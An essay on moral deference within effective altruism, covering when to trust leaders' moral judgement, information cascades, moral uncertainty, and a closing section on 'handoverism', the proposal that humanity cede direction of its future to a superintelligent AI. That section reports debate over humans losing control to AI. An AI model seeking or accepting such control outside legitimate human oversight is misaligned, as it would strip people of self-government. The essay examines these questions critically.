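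The origin of a taste doesn't settle whether it tracks something valuable. Pessimists can reply with Fileva's point that a habit of deferring weakens the abilities people need for moral thinking, which may be as true elsewhere as in the West. But this is no objection to deferring occasionally, because a person who follows the wise woman once, in a conflict that affects many others, loses very little practice. Someone who adopts other people's moral priorities throughout a career loses much more.

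### Do effective altruists defer too little?

In a reply to Savoie, Stefan Schubert complains that many effective altruists defer too little. He relies on a general rule that people considering the effects of an action should, as a first approximation, give their own beliefs about those effects no more weight than other people's. Most people fall far short of this. Schubert thinks effective altruists have moved in the right direction but probably not far enough, and that professionals at the largest organisations come closest.

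When a commenter asked for specific examples, Schubert said that none would demonstrate the point, since whether someone deferred too little depends on what one thinks is effective. But he thought some members' projects would do more good if they moved closer to the movement's consensus.

Savoie accepted that people should give equal weight to the views of others equally well placed to judge. But he pointed out that experienced people had advised against founding Charity Entrepreneurship, which he considers extremely valuable. His other example of a venture started against such advice was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder turned out to be a fraudster, so the advisers were right about one of the two. Schubert replied that deferring needn't mean joining a large organisation, because the movement also advises people to start their own projects.

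As Schubert words it, the rule covers beliefs about effects, such as how much a grant would reduce the chance of AI takeover. Deferring on those is no more puzzling than asking the way to a stadium. But Savoie warned that a member who adopts the consensus priorities also adopts the moral weights behind them. Schubert acknowledges that his examples assume fairly conventional longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top priority. He also acknowledges that readers who reject this view may disagree about who is deferring too little.

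The EA Forum essay *effective altruism has very good epistemics* (2026), a more recent defence of trusting the movement's leaders, has the same gap. Its writer and MacAskill both work at Forethought, a research organisation. The writer once wondered whether the movement had adopted its main ideas through imitation, but getting to know MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord removed most of those doubts. MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* took more than a decade of full-time work, and the writer now treats even a remark in a talk by either philosopher as the considered view of an expert. The writer also cites the movement's early warnings about pandemics and AI, and its acceptance of longtermism despite the view's unpopularity.

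The warnings are evidence of good judgement about facts. But longtermism, as one commenter objected, is a commitment to certain values. Someone who cites it as proof that the movement reasons well is assuming that longtermism is correct.

### When to defer and when to go along

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2022 post gives more specific advice. Epistemic deferring makes sense to the extent that people want an accurate answer above all else and are willing to put in the work of finding a better judge. He thinks it is desirable in these situations:

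- when someone is starting to learn a field that has something like agreed measures of progress
- when a good answer matters more than the cost of finding out whom to trust, and the person either doesn't want to master the topic or would learn little from working on it
- when a good answer matters enough to justify a thorough search for the right person to trust
- when the person intends to defer only a little

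Cotton-Barratt advises beginners to accept what their field teaches while staying intensely curious about why it might be true. He explicitly declines to extend this advice to cause prioritisation (choosing which problems to work on), which he considers a field without agreed measures of progress. He says he is more confused about what to recommend there, though hearing existing ideas certainly helps.

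Someone choosing a cause could still appeal to the third situation, since the answer is very important. But he warns that when the question is what to do, a thorough search usually requires a lot of shared context. Even a better judge can give worse advice if the two people can't tell each other enough. In the extreme case, someone reads an article and then defers to what they imagine its author would say. A member who picks a career from MacAskill's memo without ever speaking to him comes close to this.

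Cotton-Barratt is much keener on deferring to authority, and thinks people in the movement are too reluctant to ask for it. Large projects need people to follow a plan that not all of them believe in. If leaders won't openly ask for that, they tend to get cooperation by pressing everyone to adopt the leaders' beliefs, which coordinates people less well and does more damage to their thinking. He would rather members took jobs helping with someone else's agenda while keeping their own opinions. An employee can tell the boss, "I'm doing X because you told me to", and add that Y looks better. He doesn't want every job to work like this, and also values positions that leave people free to act on their conscience.

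Dowding argues that researchers follow the rulings of hospital and university ethics committees because of the committees' legal and institutional position. Researchers needn't suppose that the members know more about morality than they do.

### Saying that one is deferring

Much of the harm that worries Cotton-Barratt comes from unacknowledged deference. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a 2025 sequel to the post about decision theory and Yudkowsky, collects ways to make deference explicit. Benson-Tilsen argues that people have to defer on values as well as facts, because there are too many important questions for anyone to investigate them all.

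The simplest tool is to be open about deferring. Benson-Tilsen ranks original work as the most respectable course, open deference as respectable enough, and deferring while pretending otherwise as the least respectable. A member challenged about AI welfare can say that they haven't studied the question, name the person they trust, and suggest that the critic debate that person instead. Listeners should accept this as a decent answer and hold the person named to a higher standard of debate.

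Members should also say where they got an idea. Otherwise a listener who hears it from three people may count three opinions when all three were repeating the same one. Information cascades start this way, as people copy earlier opinions and agreement grows without new evidence. For the same reason, anyone who adjusts a probability after hearing others should also share their independent impression, the figure they started with. For values, Benson-Tilsen suggests that people state what they would do as the sole decision-maker separately from the plan they are following. A grantmaker might say, "I would put more into AI welfare, but I'm going along with my colleagues."

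A person who defers should let someone else make a judgement but keep the authority to take it back. That means monitoring how well the other person judges and knowing what would be a reason to stop deferring. Someone who can't follow the virology of COVID-19's origins can still notice that an expert's credentials are fake, or that the expert's plausible arguments have often turned out wrong. The equivalent warning signs for a moral adviser are harder to identify.

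People can sometimes avoid deferring by arguing from a weaker claim, one they can judge for themselves. Benson-Tilsen has no view on when a developing child gains a soul, but is sure a seven-day embryo doesn't have one, which is enough to settle the ethics of discarding embryos at that stage. Similarly, Nadia may not know how much an AI system's suffering counts compared with a person's, but if she is sure it counts for something, she can object to tests that cause distress and teach nobody anything.

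While mentoring newcomers to AI safety, Benson-Tilsen watched many of them go around workshops asking established people what was important and what they should work on. They were adopting a consensus, and Benson-Tilsen never found a way to make them see this or why it mattered. Benson-Tilsen also leaves open what to do when someone has to defer and there is nobody good to defer to. One tentative suggestion is to fund people who might become worth trusting.

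## Whether leaders' moral judgement deserves extra weight

Funding people who might become trustworthy only helps if someone can tell when they have become so. On factual questions, the standard check is a track record. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance to each of 100 events and about 80 of them happen, the forecaster's next figure deserves some weight. No comparable event can show that a moral adviser was right about how much an AI system's suffering matters. People can instead compare the adviser's verdicts with their own, but this is a weak test.

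### Checking a moral adviser

Suppose Nadia and an adviser answer the same list of yes-or-no moral questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. Nadia is right with probability *q* and the adviser with probability *r*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) of the questions.

| Nadia's accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time |
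|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 56% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% |

If Nadia does no better than chance, she learns nothing from the comparison. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she will agree with the better adviser on only about four more questions in every 100, and luck typically shifts that count by about five. The test works well only when she is right 90 per cent of the time, and then she is a better judge than either adviser. If her mistakes are related to an adviser's, the test can mislead her, because she will agree most with whoever shares her errors.

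Nadia can also look for indirect signs. She might ask whether the adviser stands to gain from the verdict, knows the best opposing arguments, and gives the same answer when she rewords the question. These checks would help her rule out bad advisers, but two philosophers could pass them all and still disagree about how much future people matter.

Cory Davia and Michele Palmira think moral deference makes people uneasy because the examples philosophers use lack experts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* adopts Thomas Kelly's definition of epistemic peers: two people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Davia and Palmira point out that McGrath's examples of pure deference leave out every ordinary reason for trusting someone else. If a teacher who is annoyed with a disruptive student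 asks a colleague what grade the student's paper deserves, nobody is puzzled, because the colleague is less likely to be biased. People are puzzled when John slaps a colleague at a seminar and can say only that Stephanie told him it was permissible. But if Stephanie knows no more than John and reasons no better, she is his peer, and adopting a peer's view wholesale would be a mistake on any subject. Even philosophers who want disagreeing peers to move towards each other recommend only meeting in the middle or suspending judgement.

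Davia and Palmira prefer this explanation to the one based on moral understanding. They imagine a person who knows that a neurosurgeon will erase all memory of their deliberation once they have decided. This person would lose no lasting understanding by deferring, yet deferring still seems suspicious to Davia and Palmira. They admit that intuitions about such strange cases can be unreliable.

They don't deny that moral experts exist. Their claim covers only cases where the two people are equals, and they define pure deference more narrowly than many philosophers do. By their definition, Enoch's narrator does not purely defer to Alon, because Alon stays calm when the narrator gets carried away.

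Leaders' moral judgement may deserve extra weight, since people differ in how long and how well they have thought about moral questions. Kelly's definition of a peer mentions arguments as well as evidence, so a philosopher who has spent ten years on the ethics of future people is not the peer of a newcomer who has read one blog post. The newcomer has a reason to move towards the philosopher's view.

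But other philosophers have spent just as long on the question and disagree. In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* (2025), Marcus Davis of the research organisation Rethink Priorities compares such questions to an imagined scientific dispute in which ten theories compete to explain the origin of life and decades of work have produced no decisive evidence. Davis thinks an outsider should give no theory much more than a one in ten chance, and that even a specialist could hardly justify much more than one in five, however confident specialists sound. Years of study can therefore make someone better informed than a newcomer without showing the newcomer which well-informed person to follow.

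Researchers could test part of this by giving experienced members and newcomers the same moral problems in different wordings and orders. They could then compare how consistently each group answers and how accurately it explains opposing views. If the experienced members did no better, that would be a good reason to give leaders' judgement less weight, but a better performance would be harder to interpret because a person can be consistently wrong.

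### Counting the people who agree

Nadia may be more impressed by how many leaders agree than by any one leader. How impressed she should be depends on whether they reached their views independently.

A commenter on Savoie's post illustrated this while objecting to Schubert's rule that people should give others' beliefs the same weight as their own. Two equally rational people start with odds of 1:6 on some claim, a probability of about 14 per cent. Each finds evidence that the other has not seen. One ends up at 2:1 (67 per cent) and the other at 1:2 (33 per cent). If they split the difference, both will settle at around 50 per cent. But each can work out how strong the other's evidence was:

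- The first person moved from 1:6 to 2:1, so their evidence multiplied the odds by 12.
- The second person moved from 1:6 to 1:2, so their evidence multiplied the odds by 3.
- Together, the evidence takes the odds from 1:6 to 36:6, which is 6:1, or about 86 per cent.

The first person should become *more* confident after talking to someone less confident, because both found evidence for the claim.

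Suppose a third person also reports odds of 1:2. If this person has found separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 18:1, or about 95 per cent. If they copied the second person, the odds stay at 6:1. Someone who mistook five copyists for independent thinkers would multiply by 3 five times and reach 1,458:1, which is near certainty, without any new evidence.

Moral questions rarely meet the condition that each person's evidence is separate. Two forecasters may have different contacts inside an AI company, but the evidence on how much future people count consists largely of arguments and thought experiments that anyone can read. Two members persuaded by the same chapter provide much less support for its conclusion than two persuaded by different arguments, even if neither member copied the other.

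In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen warns that cascades grow stronger when people choose whom to trust based on whom others already trust. People who follow the same leader also tend to leave the same possibilities unexplored, and if they expect to defer anyway, they have less reason to look for new information. A commenter compared this to a forecasting tournament in which almost everyone copies the early favourite, which makes the result useless unless the favourite happens to be very good. The commenter thought people should stop deferring. Benson-Tilsen thinks the world is too complicated for that and wants people to learn which kinds of deference do the most damage.

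*The problem of graceful deference* describes how a cascade might work on a moral question. When Benson-Tilsen brings up reprogenetics, the use of technology to influence the genes of future children, people often raise an objection, concede that it doesn't hold up, and then look for another. Benson-Tilsen suspects that many of them oppose it because other people do, and make up reasons because admitting this would be embarrassing. Someone who hasn't thought about the question may be right to follow society's judgement. But when people invent reasons for a view they took from others, they make it look as though many people have independently found something wrong with reprogenetics.

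Benson-Tilsen describes the AI safety field's neglect of political persuasion as a correlated failure, in which many people made the same mistake because they were all following Yudkowsky. On this account, the field suffered even though it had chosen its leader well, because Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on the subject. Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy years earlier, disputed that in the comments. Dai thought several of Yudkowsky's judgements had been obvious mistakes at the time, including the idea that a small, safety-minded team could win the race to build advanced AI. Dai suggested that people had mistaken skill in explaining the problem for skill in choosing what to do about it. If that is right, the field also picked the wrong person to follow on strategy. A moral philosopher's followers could make the same error by mistaking skill in setting out arguments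 for skill in weighing them.

Funding can also produce agreement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives grants to people who run local groups. A former manager of these grants wrote in 2026 that, between 2018 and 2021, CEA evaluated them mainly by looking for group members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. This gave organisers a strong incentive to push members towards careers that CEA would recognise as impactful, whether or not the members agreed with CEA's assessment. The same organisers often gave members individual career advice. The former manager now considers the approach a mistake but finds it hard to say how much it changed what people did.

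The former manager also thinks that people who share the movement's principles but not its usual conclusions tend to drift away. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly on whether AI should come first. If 80 per cent of those who say yes stay, but only 20 per cent of those who say no, the group will have 40 supporters and 10 opponents. Support will have risen from half to four fifths without anyone changing their mind.

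AI safety researchers may be especially exposed to these pressures. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of them share funders, offices and social circles, and in such a setting "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

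Other communities may well defer more. In reply to the former manager, one commenter judged that environmentalists and Unitarian Universalists defer far more than effective altruists, and academics significantly more. Another, with nine years in physics and materials science, disagreed, saying that scientists had to back their claims with evidence, while effective altruists sometimes deferred to bloggers with no expertise. The first commenter then acknowledged having lumped together deference to leaders and to orthodoxy. Under Savoie's post, someone else had suggested that effective altruists don't defer more than other people but are more likely to admit it.

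The commenters were giving personal impressions and had no survey to cite. A useful survey would ask members how much weight they give to future people and AI systems, what they thought before hearing others' views, and whose judgement changed their minds. Researchers could then trace how many separate sources the agreement came from. They would also need to survey former members, or they would miss how disagreement affects who stays.

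### Whether there are moral facts to know

Even if Nadia found a group of careful, independent thinkers, she might wonder what they were supposed to be experts about. In 2011 McGrath raised a related problem for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts and that they don't depend on what anyone believes or prefers. Davia and Palmira set it out as follows:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
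2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Moral deference does seem suspicious.
4. Therefore, moral realism is false.

Trusting someone else's moral judgement seems stranger than trusting a geographer who says that Tartu is in Estonia. Yet if there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and trusting those people should seem just as normal. McGrath presented this as a puzzle for moral realists, since people who think there are no moral facts can easily explain the difference. Her own solution is that people who defer can't act for the reasons that make an action right.

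Davia and Palmira argue that the puzzle also affects some philosophers who reject realism. Christine Korsgaard, for instance, thinks moral requirements come from commitments that every agent must have, so the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom one asks. Davia and Palmira's own solution is that McGrath's examples involve only peers, not experts. If either solution works, people can feel uneasy about moral deference even though there are moral facts, so the unease is weak evidence against realism.

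If realism is false, a leader's judgement might still be useful. Suppose what matters to Nadia is what she would value after long reflection. A leader who started with similar intuitions and has thought for longer may give her some idea of what she would come to value. How much she can learn depends on how alike they are, so the same leader's judgement could deserve weight from Nadia and none from her neighbour. Some anti-realists doubt that reflection would lead a person to one particular set of values. They think people partly have to decide what to value, and to the extent that Nadia has to decide, no adviser could tell her the answer in advance.

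Davis argues that people should not be very confident about which cause is best, even if there are moral facts. One of his examples is a table from Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which compares five views about the value of creating people across twelve test cases. Every view has trouble with at least one case. Beckstead favoured the view that came out best, but noted that a different set of cases might have produced a different winner. Davis doesn't think anyone could reasonably be 90 per cent sure of a view on evidence like this.

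People who are uncertain also need a way to combine several moral views into one decision. If we ignore future people, the invented grant could either save 80,000 lives in expectation, by reducing the risk of AI takeover, or spare a million AI systems from serious suffering. Nadia thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI systems don't count at all, and a 40 per cent chance that sparing one is worth half as much as saving a person, in which case the AI welfare work would be worth 500,000 lives.

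| Method | Reasoning | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likelier view | AI systems probably don't count | All to takeover work |
| Weight each view's valuation by its probability | 0.4 × 500,000 = 200,000, which is more than 80,000 | All to AI welfare work |
| Give each view a share of the money | 60 per cent and 40 per cent | Split between them |

Nadia's beliefs are the same in every row. Davis found differences just as large using a tool built by Rethink Priorities. With the same moral views and facts, at least 75 per cent of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to preventing global catastrophes, depending on the method. Under one voting method, adding a tenth project to a list of nine substantially changed the result.

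So a member who adopts a leader's ranking may also adopt the leader's way of handling moral uncertainty, probably without noticing. MacAskill and Ord have defended the method in the second row. Davis thinks even a compelling philosophical argument for it is weaker evidence than a single randomised trial, and most effective altruists would hesitate to rely on just one trial. He takes this as a reason to spread resources across causes. It is also a reason not to give a confident leader much extra weight, though Nadia should be just as wary of her own confidence.

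One commenter, a committed anti-realist, agreed that philosophical evidence is fragile but denied that people must therefore stay uncertain. The commenter thought that someone who understands the options may reasonably form a firm conviction about, say, whether creating happy people is morally important, even though others disagree. In the commenter's view, this doesn't mean that anything goes in ethics, since people can reason badly about their own values. The commenter also pointed out that moral philosophers are often very confident, and argued that if their disagreement makes confidence unreasonable, it is hard to see why anyone should treat them as experts.

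Davis replied that most English-speaking philosophers lean towards realism, so anti-realism can hardly be obvious. He added that the two positions might lead to similar behaviour, because people who disagree would need a way to compromise whether or not there was a right answer. That seems true of a foundation whose staff have different values, but less clearly true of a single donor, who on the anti-realist view may have nobody to compromise with.

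No experiment could decide between moral realism and anti-realism. If people from very different traditions reasoned separately and kept arriving at the same moral weights, that would be some evidence for realism. Disagreement that persisted among people who knew all the same facts and arguments would be some evidence against it.

### Handing the future to AI

In November 2026 a public dispute began over whether people in AI hold values that the rest of society should accept. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo described "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but trust AI to direct its future. Teslo had recently moved to San Francisco and found that many people there saw this as one of the better outcomes. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, would let a godlike AI decide where it and humanity should go, once people were satisfied that it was aligned.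 Teslo objects that this leaves little room for self-determination and that most of humanity has never consented to it.

Part of this disagreement is factual, since Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. But two people could agree that an AI would make everyone healthier and happier and still disagree about whether to let it rule. The answer depends on how much it matters for people to govern themselves, which expertise in machine learning doesn't help to answer.

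On 25 November Madison Mills of Axios reported, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that many people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems, and that executives at other companies were criticising this view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected it the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", Amanda Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also warned against people losing control.

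Observers disagreed about what Amodei believes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), called the Axios account uncharitable and said the denial matched Amodei's earlier public statements. His complaint is that the companies disavow handover without having a better plan, other than not building superintelligence at all. Connor Williams disbelieved the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), citing Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Someone who wanted to defer to Amodei on this would first have to work out what his view was. *Dangers of deference* warns that followers may adopt beliefs they have wrongly read into a leader's behaviour.

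The effective altruism movement is part of the dispute too. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Williams says the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. A member who gives AI welfare a very high weight because a leader says it deserves it could therefore be taking a side without realising it.

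Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Even if the figure is accurate, people who share employers, funders and friends have probably not all reached that view independently. The wider public seems to disagree. In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Teslo concludes from a survey of just over 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that Americans don't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. A poll can't show how much self-government is worth. But if it would be wrong to hand over control of people's future without their consent, their opposition is itself a reason not to do it, even if the leaders who favour it have thought about the question for much longer.
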